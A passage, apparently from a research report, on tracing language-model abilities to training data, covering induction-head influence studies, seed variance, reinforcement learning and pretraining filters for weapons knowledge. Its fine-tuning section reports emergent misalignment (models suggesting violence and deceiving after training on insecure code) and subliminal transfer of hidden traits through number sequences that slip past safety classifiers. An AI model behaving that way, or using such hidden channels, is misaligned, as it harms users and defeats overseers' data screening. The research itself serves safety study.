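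Unlike Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues, they included the parameters that control attention, and calculated influence from copies of the model saved while the head was forming.

Researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and scored every training sequence from the period when the induction head formed, between 0.8 and 1.2 million per model. They then repeated that period of training, either ignoring roughly the most influential tenth of the sequences when adjusting the parameters or adding extra copies of them. As controls, they removed or repeated the same number of randomly chosen sequences.

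In all four models, removing the influential sequences weakened or delayed the induction head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating random sequences had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which supply the information about preceding tokens that an induction head uses. This is good causal evidence that the ranking identifies text that helps these heads form, and unlike most tests of influence estimates, it comes from pretraining.

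Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive. They often came from LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, or XML, which labels pieces of data with tags. Others were computer code, database rows, or the same few letters repeated. Someone looking for text that teaches a model to learn from examples would be unlikely to pick these, but they show the skill in its simplest form, because a model can predict most of an XML file by copying earlier tags. Induction heads learn directly from such text.

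As a further control, the researchers inserted text with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases, matched for subject and predictability. This text had less effect than the sequences with the highest influence, so simple repetition does not fully explain the ranking.

Chen, Luo and Pan also asked a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential sequences and write programs that generate new text with those patterns. Adding this artificial text strengthened the induction head by 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the period. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model worked better in the 160-million-parameter model than patterns from the larger model itself, so for this simple mechanism, a small model could be used to find helpful patterns for a model eleven times its size. They also ranked sequences for OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, but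 did not retrain those models to test the rankings.

### Concentrated influence and collective formation

The most influential tenth of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Two other results contradict the idea that an induction head depends on those sequences.

The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the influential sequences or repeated them. In a separate test, the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of all sequences during the period, and the head still became noticeably stronger.

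A rough calculation shows how these findings fit together. Suppose that the top tenth provides half of the influence and that contributions add up. Sequences in the top tenth then contribute, on average, nine times as much as those in the rest of the corpus. A model that skips the top tenth still learns at half the usual speed, so it needs about twice as much text to reach the same point. The influential sequences make the head form sooner, but the rest of the corpus is enough to form it eventually. The corpus is highly redundant, as in the earlier example where any 200 of 1,000 documents were enough.

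Chen, Luo and Pan describe the influential sequences as necessary for the head's development, which is too strong given these results. An experimenter who compared the models during the delay would find that removal had left the model without an ability, but would find almost no difference later. A removal test can therefore give opposite answers depending on when training stops, and a model whose training stops early may lack an ability it was about to acquire.

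Influential sequences occurred at a steady rate throughout the period, so a sudden supply of special text does not explain the head's sudden appearance either. When the researchers replaced the sequences around the moment of emergence with influential ones from earlier or later in training, those worked too. This supports Chen, Luo and Pan's view that small contributions accumulate until the model crosses a threshold. But the researchers did not train a model on a corpus with no LaTeX, XML or similar text, so their experiment does not show whether ordinary prose would be enough for the head to form.

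In-context learning, measured as Olsson and colleagues measured it, weakened and strengthened along with the induction head, which fits the idea that the head causes it. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other components, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden causes.

Tracing a single head may also overstate how much a text matters to the capability as a whole. In the 160-million-parameter model, changes to the training data greatly weakened some heads while strengthening others, as if the stronger heads had taken over the function of the weaker ones.

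### The same text with different seeds

Unlike the experiments described so far, which changed the training text, Zhao and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs solving many of the longer sums and others almost none. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably get the most common result.

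In another experiment, they trained 80 models on artificial English, including sentences such as "My unicorn does move" and the matching question "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure, as in English, and the other based only on word order. They then used new questions to test which rule each model had learned. When 10 per cent of the other training sentences had a structure that favoured the English rule, some models applied it almost every time and others never did. Increasing the percentage made models more likely to learn the English rule, but some still learned the wrong rule at 100 per cent.

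In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with partly reset language models, the smaller model was Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They continued training it on news articles mixed with practice questions for MMLU:

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near zero |
| 10% | One group near zero, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

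Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the runs near zero had failed to learn to answer in the required form. Learning that form is a modest skill, and resetting the top of a finished model differs from pretraining it from the beginning. Still, more practice questions made a run more likely to succeed, and at intermediate numbers of questions the seed determined which runs did.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers, so the scoring rule did not cause it. The runs' losses on the training text formed a single group. A developer who monitored only those losses would not have seen that the runs differed in this way.

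Retraining tests therefore need many seeds to measure how much a set of documents changes the probability of acquiring an ability. Suppose that 60 per cent of runs on a full corpus acquire the ability, compared with 30 per cent of runs on a corpus without the suspected documents, so that the documents double the chance of acquiring it. If an experimenter trains one model on each corpus, the chance that only the first model has the ability is just 42 per cent. There is a 12 per cent chance that only the second has it, which would suggest that the documents hindered the ability, and a 46 per cent chance that the two models agree. Using the same seed for both models, as Dai and colleagues did in their grammar experiment, makes the comparison fairer, but the test must still be repeated with many seeds.

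### What changes inside the model

Baherwani and colleagues compared training runs just before and just after they gained an ability, to find what had changed within each run. They used ten runs of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The tasks included repeating a string of numbers from the prompt, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence had received something.

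On the number-copying task, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the research, describes one 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 60 per cent.

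To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last saved copy that failed with the first that succeeded. They gave both copies the same prompt and recorded each attention head's weights in the later copy. They then forced one head at a time in the earlier copy to use the later weights and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Transferring the weights of the 16 heads that had helped most recovered most of the improvement.

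For copying, two of the important heads had the same functions as the pair in the "cat sat" example. One drew on the previous token, and the other found the token to copy. In the task with two people, the final token drew heavily on the wrong name, "John", before the change and mainly on "Mary" afterwards.

This is strong evidence that attention was limiting the models' performance on these tasks, all of which depend heavily on selecting the right earlier tokens. In three of the four, the answer is already in the prompt. The fourth, multiplication, also requires calculation, so correct attention may account for less of it. Each analysis used a single prompt, although abilities emerged at different times for different prompts within the same task. Consecutive saved copies were usually 1,000 steps apart, during which a Pythia model trains on about two billion tokens, so a change that looks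 sudden may have happened over a lot of text.

To study why attention patterns are hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an odd-or-even task like the one Michaud and colleagues had used, in which the answer depended on three positions in a string of 16 bits. Using only two of the correct positions doesn't help, because the third bit can always reverse the answer, so a model gets little guidance until it has found all three. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the task was hardest when about half of the positions mattered. When the researchers built a preference for the correct positions into the attention heads, the long period without progress disappeared and the model learned almost immediately.

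This explains how steady training can lead to an abrupt improvement, and why its timing varies between runs. The starting weights determine how close each attention head is to a useful pattern, and the order of the training text affects how the weights change from there.

### What the text leaves undecided

All ten runs of a small Pythia model train on the same documents with different random seeds, so if five gain an ability and five do not, the documents cannot explain the difference. The documents still affect how likely a run is to gain the ability, and they may be necessary, since removing them might prevent all ten runs from succeeding. But they are not sufficient, so even a perfect list of useful documents could not show whether or when a particular run would gain the ability.

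The seed also affects the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 runs to the original Pythia models to make ten at each of five sizes, the runs train on the text in different orders. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the starting weights, but their comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the text order. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Dodge and colleagues on fine-tuning, in which the starting weights and data order contributed equally to the variation. If order matters, a document might help one run because it comes at the right time but make no difference to another.

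*PolyPythias* also found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions, and the timing of some abilities is quite predictable. Aoyama and colleagues found that the following formula predicts when induction heads form in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

training steps needed ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. The predicted and actual amounts of training text correlated at 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, and results varied little across three seeds. According to the formula, quadrupling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 40 per cent but multiplies the amount of text needed by 2.4. The number of examples a model needs to learn the skill therefore depends on how the developer trains the model.

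These results seem to conflict with the variation that Baherwani and colleagues found. One likely explanation is that induction heads help with repeated phrases in almost every kind of text, so training constantly favours them, while long strings of numbers that repeat exactly are much rarer. Even in Baherwani and colleagues' study, the smaller models learned to complete a repeated word early in training.

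Larger models may vary less because they have more attention heads. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares the heads to lottery tickets, since any one head might learn the right pattern. For example, if each head independently had a 3 per cent chance of learning a particular pattern during training, the chance that at least one of h heads learned it would be 1 − 0.97^h.

| Pythia model | Attention heads | Chance that at least one finds the pattern |
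|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 24 | 52% |
| 70 million parameters | 48 | 77% |
| 160 million parameters | 144 | 99% |

Under these assumptions, the seed determines the outcome for the smallest model and hardly matters for the largest, though all three train on the same text. Real heads are not independent, and an ability may need several to work together. But in the experiments with bits, Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads improved learning, even when they shrank each head to keep the total width the same. On a second artificial task, very small heads learned more slowly, so more heads help only if each is large enough. The explanation is less certain for language models because the Pythia models also differ in many other ways.

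Different data can also make a capability easier to learn. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models first on artificial sequences with no natural language, such as nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier than models trained only on ordinary text, even after counting the extra training. The artificial sequences did not consistently help with continuing a numbered list. The evidence is weak because there were only four seeds and results varied a lot between runs, but it suggests that data with no apparent connection to a capability can affect when that capability appears.

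Larger models can vary more between training runs than smaller ones. On the question task, Zhao and colleagues found that three-layer models all scored around 70 per cent, while six-layer models split between 100 per cent and zero. The smaller models had too little capacity to learn either rule consistently. Variation can therefore be low when a model is too small to learn a skill, high when it is just large enough, and low again when success is almost certain. A capability that has only just emerged in the largest models may be at the middle stage, where results vary most. Developers rarely train such a model more than once, so they cannot tell whether another run on the same text would have produced the capability.

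## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers can repeat fine-tuning even on models they lack the resources to pretrain, and they choose the examples. When fine-tuning changes the model, they know which text they added, so they can check whether reading the examples or scoring them with an attribution method would have led to the same explanation as the experiment.

### Facts that no example states

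*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that its training examples only imply. The researchers gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples of the distance or direction between one of them and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

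None of the fine-tuning examples named the hidden city. When asked which city "City 50337" was, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked what people eat there, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57 per cent, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

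A distance of 16,900 kilometres from Sydney puts a city on a large circle. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules one of them out. In principle, then, a handful of the 5,045 examples for each city would be enough to locate it, and removing any single example should change nothing. The experiment did not measure how many examples the models needed.

A coin task gives a clearer minimum for the number of examples needed. The models trained on the results of single flips and had to work out whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. One flip gives little evidence, because a head is only 1.14 times as likely with the 80 per cent coin. Telling the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the learning has a known source in the training flips but is spread across many of them. From the probabilities that the models gave to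 the two answers, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

The models had probably drawn these conclusions during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on both the cities and the coins, so the fine-tuned models were probably not recalling examples and working out the answer when asked.

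Treutlein and colleagues built their datasets for this purpose, but the results were still unreliable. When the examples mixed two mathematical functions without naming either, the models identified the functions more often than the baseline but did poorly overall. The researchers think that models of that time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous in this way, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The 25,225 examples explain only part of the ability, because the model could not have named Paris without first learning from pretraining text where it is.

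An example's effect can also depend on whether other examples support it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from a source when other training examples supported its claims than when they contradicted them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The next two experiments are about dispositions (what a model tends to do or prefer) rather than capabilities. They are relevant because they test the assumption that someone can tell what an example will teach by reading it.

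Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Matched training on secure code did not have this effect. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values or intentions. "Emergent" here refers to the spread from a narrow task to general behaviour, not to an ability that appears as models grow.

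Wang and colleagues got the same result with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took three quarters. Correcting a few of the bad answers would most likely change nothing, as in the earlier example of a skill that needs 200 documents out of 1,000.

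Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that deception rose by 23 percentage points, but it also cites a study in which fine-tuning on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code made all four models tested less aligned, including two larger Qwen models. Rao, Gong and colleagues also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). A little training on good advice seemed to reverse it quickly, but they found that this result depended largely on the good answers being longer than the bad ones.

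Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, and fine-tuning on matched harmless data had almost no effect. The misalignment is therefore real in many models, but the examples alone do not determine its form. The starting model also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

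To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern that had become stronger, which they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers strengthens the kind who would give them.

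If that is right, the trace should continue back into the pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar patterns in four open-weight models. They found many descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' own corpora are secret, so they used a public corpus that is probably similar.

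They then fine-tuned three of the models on documents they had found. Models trained on the original human-written text gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent in about a third of its answers. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the rate to as much as 10.4 per cent, with far less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0 per cent under the same conditions. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style. These results don't show that the models originally learned the patterns from the documents. Testing that would require pretraining models without them.

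### Traits that pass through numbers

Unlike flawed programs, the training examples in experiments by Cloud and colleagues contained no visible sign of the trait they passed on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than these numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

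They also proved a theorem about it, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose that the student answers any number x with θ·x and that the teacher, after acquiring some trait, answers with (θ + δ)·x. Their answers differ by δ·x. If the loss is half the square of that difference, a training step changes θ by

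step size × x² × δ

For any nonzero x, x² is positive, so the step goes towards the teacher. The subject of the question affects only how far θ moves. The theorem does not guarantee that the trait will be strong enough to notice. It also concerns a teacher whose parameters differ from the student's, so it does not directly cover a teacher that differs only in its instructions.

In practice, the transfer often fails. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. They fine-tuned a Qwen model, the student, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They used Qwen's usual system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. The table shows how often the student's answers mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning,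 8.9 per cent did.

| LoRA rank | Same system prompt as in fine-tuning | No system prompt | ChatGPT's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

The preference was strong only at middling LoRA ranks and with the same prompt. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer even in Qwen. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This conclusion is well supported for the open-weight models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

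Traits transfer most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait transferred between different models when the questions covered many subjects. Some capabilities can transfer this way too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions experiments in which a student learned to predict the outputs of a small random network.

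The same paper describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced much of the cause to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Hiding those tokens during training mostly prevented the transfer. The cause is therefore in the text, but finding it requires comparing what different teachers would write, and a person reading the numbers would have no reason to suspect one more than another. For data like this, a record of which model wrote each example can be more informative than the example's content.

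Egan and colleagues fine-tuned one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for the parameter change that was most consistent across them. What the model learned about each task varied between datasets, but the teacher's preference for an animal produced a similar change every time. This allowed them to find the trait without examining individual examples.

Harmful data can also go unnoticed after screening or dilution. Vetter and colleagues trained four models on bad medical, legal and security answers, and all four became misaligned even though safety classifiers had screened out the answers they flagged as dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" grew stronger when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, before their tests showed any misalignment.

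### Finding a cause that is already known

Even if reading the examples is an unreliable way to find the harmful ones, an attribution method might pick them out. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on datasets of half harmless and half harmful examples. The harmful half of each dataset contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics.

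Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with their own version. Both use the formula from the toy example about the sky, where f is the behaviour to explain. The ordinary method usually sets f to the probability of a particular answer, so the highest-scoring training examples may only share that answer's vocabulary. The new method sets f to the strength of an internal pattern associated with "evil" answers. For one violent answer that happened to mention identity checks and speech laws, the ordinary method scored examples about legal terms and tax relief highly, while the new one did so for examples about criminality and oppression.

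They then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned again, which substantially reduced the models' "evil" scores on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a much higher evil score than training on everything. With insecure code, the full mixture produced a score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples produced a score about ten times as high. Attribution can therefore identify a known cause, and a minority of examples can account for much of the effect.

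The new version did best overall. A much faster method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the pattern, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 1,160 seconds. It worked well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour, as with offensive opinions, but sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes. Mathematical mistakes are the harder and more relevant case because the text shows no visible connection between a wrong sum and an evil answer.

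Even so, this test was easier than tracing an emergent capability would be. Half the examples were harmful, all of them came from a short fine-tuning run, and the researchers knew which behaviour to look for. The relevant text may be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. The ranking also leaves out whatever pretraining contributed, including the internal pattern itself.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

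Developers now use reinforcement learning to produce much of their models' skill in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so nobody has to supply a worked solution.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, compares the attempts at each problem with one another:

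advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a point each, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training step raises the probability of the correct attempts and lowers that of the others. If all eight attempts fail, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A group of eight contains a success about 8 per cent of the time if the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, and almost never if it solves it once in a million.

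This suggests that reinforcement learning can only build on what a model already does occasionally. Researchers have long disputed whether it ever creates an ability.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

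A hypothetical example shows how the ranking of two models can reverse. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. Reinforcement learning raises this chance to 90 per cent on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
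| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts.

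Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had answered correctly. It had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made models better at finding solutions already within their reach and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, however, widened that range.

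Later experiments partly support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a separate run, much longer training raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly selected among reasoning patterns present in the pretraining data, and observed no new ones.

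*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on steps a model can already perform lets it build solutions it could not produce before. The two sides may be describing the same process. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each step to 98 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but by any practical test it has gained an ability, which would count as emergent under the definition used here.

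Pass@k would miss the base model's ability in that case without tens of thousands of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a base model can reach, not as the limit itself. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on harder tasks near the edge of its competence.

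Yue and colleagues also tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained with the methods of early 2025. Their results do not show whether the same limits apply to later systems that have solved open mathematical problems. Testing this would require those systems' base models, which the developers keep private.

### Where the useful behaviour comes from

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same reinforcement learning helps some models more than others. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with three billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of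 the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these behaviors, and reinforcement learning then raised its performance to Qwen's level. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed these behaviors, but solutions of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help.

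They got a similar result by training Llama further on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of these habits. Llama then improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. This is unusually direct evidence that the kind of text used in pretraining can determine whether a model later gains an ability from its own attempts, but it doesn't trace the ability to particular pages.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with models whose training data the researchers controlled from the start. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. Training on selected text between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone. *RL Excursions during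 Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that targeted pretraining data mattered more than model size. It also found that reinforcement learning early in pretraining can widen the range of a model's outputs, which counts against the idea that it only narrows them.

### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards contain no information about whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

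The result does not hold generally. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Contamination may explain part of the difference. When given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Another explanation is that a standard limit on the size of each training step favours answers the model was already likely to give. For Qwen, these often involve reasoning written as computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's answers are, and maintains that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

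*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. Its experiments gave OLMo-2 random tokens instead of problems, along with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction could apparently draw out useful behaviour, which the random rewards then sometimes strengthened. An experimenter who looked only at the rewarded problems would wrongly credit them with a skill that came from elsewhere.

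### What counts as a training example

Pretraining uses text that exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts at problems, which it writes during training and which another run would not reproduce. Removing one problem changes the model slightly, which changes its attempts at every later problem. A retraining test therefore cannot remove one example and keep all the others the same.

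In reinforcement learning, what a model learns depends on the scores its outputs receive as well as on the outputs themselves. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a hidden preference for a particular animal scored them. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the small model's preferences shifted towards that animal, although it had trained only on its own text, which did not mention animals. The shifts were small, but they disappeared when the researchers removed the differences in scoring between judges with different preferences. Reading everything the model wrote would not have revealed the cause. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect when they rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice, which made it broadly misaligned without any examples written by another model.

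Tracing an ability gained through reinforcement learning would have to cover the reward, the tasks and the pretraining text. For Countdown, the reward favours attempts that reach the target, the puzzles make checking and starting again worthwhile, and the pretraining text makes the model likely to try these habits in the first place. An investigator could vary each of these three factors separately and rerun the reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* varied the tasks and found that models got better at unfamiliar problems only when the training problems were harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning.

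To trace successful attempts to individual documents, the investigator could save them and use an influence function to find the pretraining passages that made them more probable. Early successes would be the most informative, because later ones also reflect what the model has learned from its own attempts. To test the resulting list, the investigator would pretrain a model without those passages and repeat the reinforcement learning, using several seeds for each stage.

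## Trials of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can use the retraining test as a safeguard against dangerous abilities. They remove a whole class of text, such as papers about dangerous viruses, and pretrain a model on the rest. If this model lacks an ability that an otherwise identical model has, the ability depended on something in the removed class. The result doesn't show which documents mattered, but redundancy among documents is less likely to hide the effect because a filter removes thousands or millions of them at once.

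### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing certain words. It takes little compute but also removes harmless documents, since a word like "virus" also occurs in articles about computers. A classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled examples, instead scores each document by how likely it is to be unwanted. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

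Precision is the share of the removed documents that really are unwanted, and recall is the share of the unwanted documents that the filter removes. A lower threshold usually improves recall and worsens precision. Researchers often combine the two in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that 10,000 of the million documents in a corpus are dangerous. Three thresholds might give these results:

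| Threshold | Documents removed | Dangerous ones removed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Dangerous ones left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 5,700 | 95% | 57% | 0.71 | 4,300 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 8,500 | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 1,500 |
| Low | 40,000 | 9,800 | 24.5% | 98% | 0.39 | 200 |

The middle threshold has the best F1. But if the model can learn the skill from 1,000 dangerous documents, only the low threshold removes enough of them to prevent it, and that threshold also removes 30,200 harmless documents. With a corpus ten times as large, even the low threshold would leave 2,000 dangerous documents, so the model could still learn the skill.

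### Removing text about weapons

The filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters mentioned earlier come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted to keep the models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. A language model compiled a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. About 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents contained two or more of these terms.

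One filtered model trained without any of these documents. Another used the same filter for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. Both models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. The blocklist and classifier together took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The main test was the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to weapons but not themselves dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent, so the ordinary test could hardly distinguish knowledge from use of this strategy. They therefore made two stricter versions, one that left out questions other models could answer from the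 options alone, and one in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

When they rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options listed, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. These results are strong causal evidence that the unfiltered model's knowledge depended on the removed text, but the blocklist was so broad that much of this text was probably irrelevant.

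O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though the documents weren't meant to contain correct answers. The researchers suspect that familiarity with biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score after adding text therefore doesn't prove that the text taught the answers.

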